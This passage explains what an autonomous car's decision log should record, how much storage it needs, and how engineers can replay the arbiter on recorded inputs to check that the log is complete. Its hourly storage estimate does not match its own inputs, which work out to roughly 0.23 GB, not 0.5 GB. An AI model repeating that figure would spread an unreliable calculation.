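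| Versions of the software, map and settings | Which earlier evidence applies to this car |
| The command sent to the brakes and steering, and the car's measured response | Whether the car carried out the decision |

This log takes little storage compared with video. If each of three channels reports a trajectory of 50 points with four numbers each, and a world model of 100 objects with ten numbers each, the log grows by about 0.5 gigabytes an hour at four bytes per number and ten cycles a second. A car could keep it for all its driving, not just the seconds around a crash, so engineers could also count the switches and near-ties that ended well. Those counts would provide the number of switches used in the distance calculation.

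Engineers can check whether a log is complete by running the arbiter alone on the recorded inputs. In every cycle, it should make the same choice as it did originally. If it doesn't, the original choice depended on something the log left out, and the missing item may be what they need after an accident.
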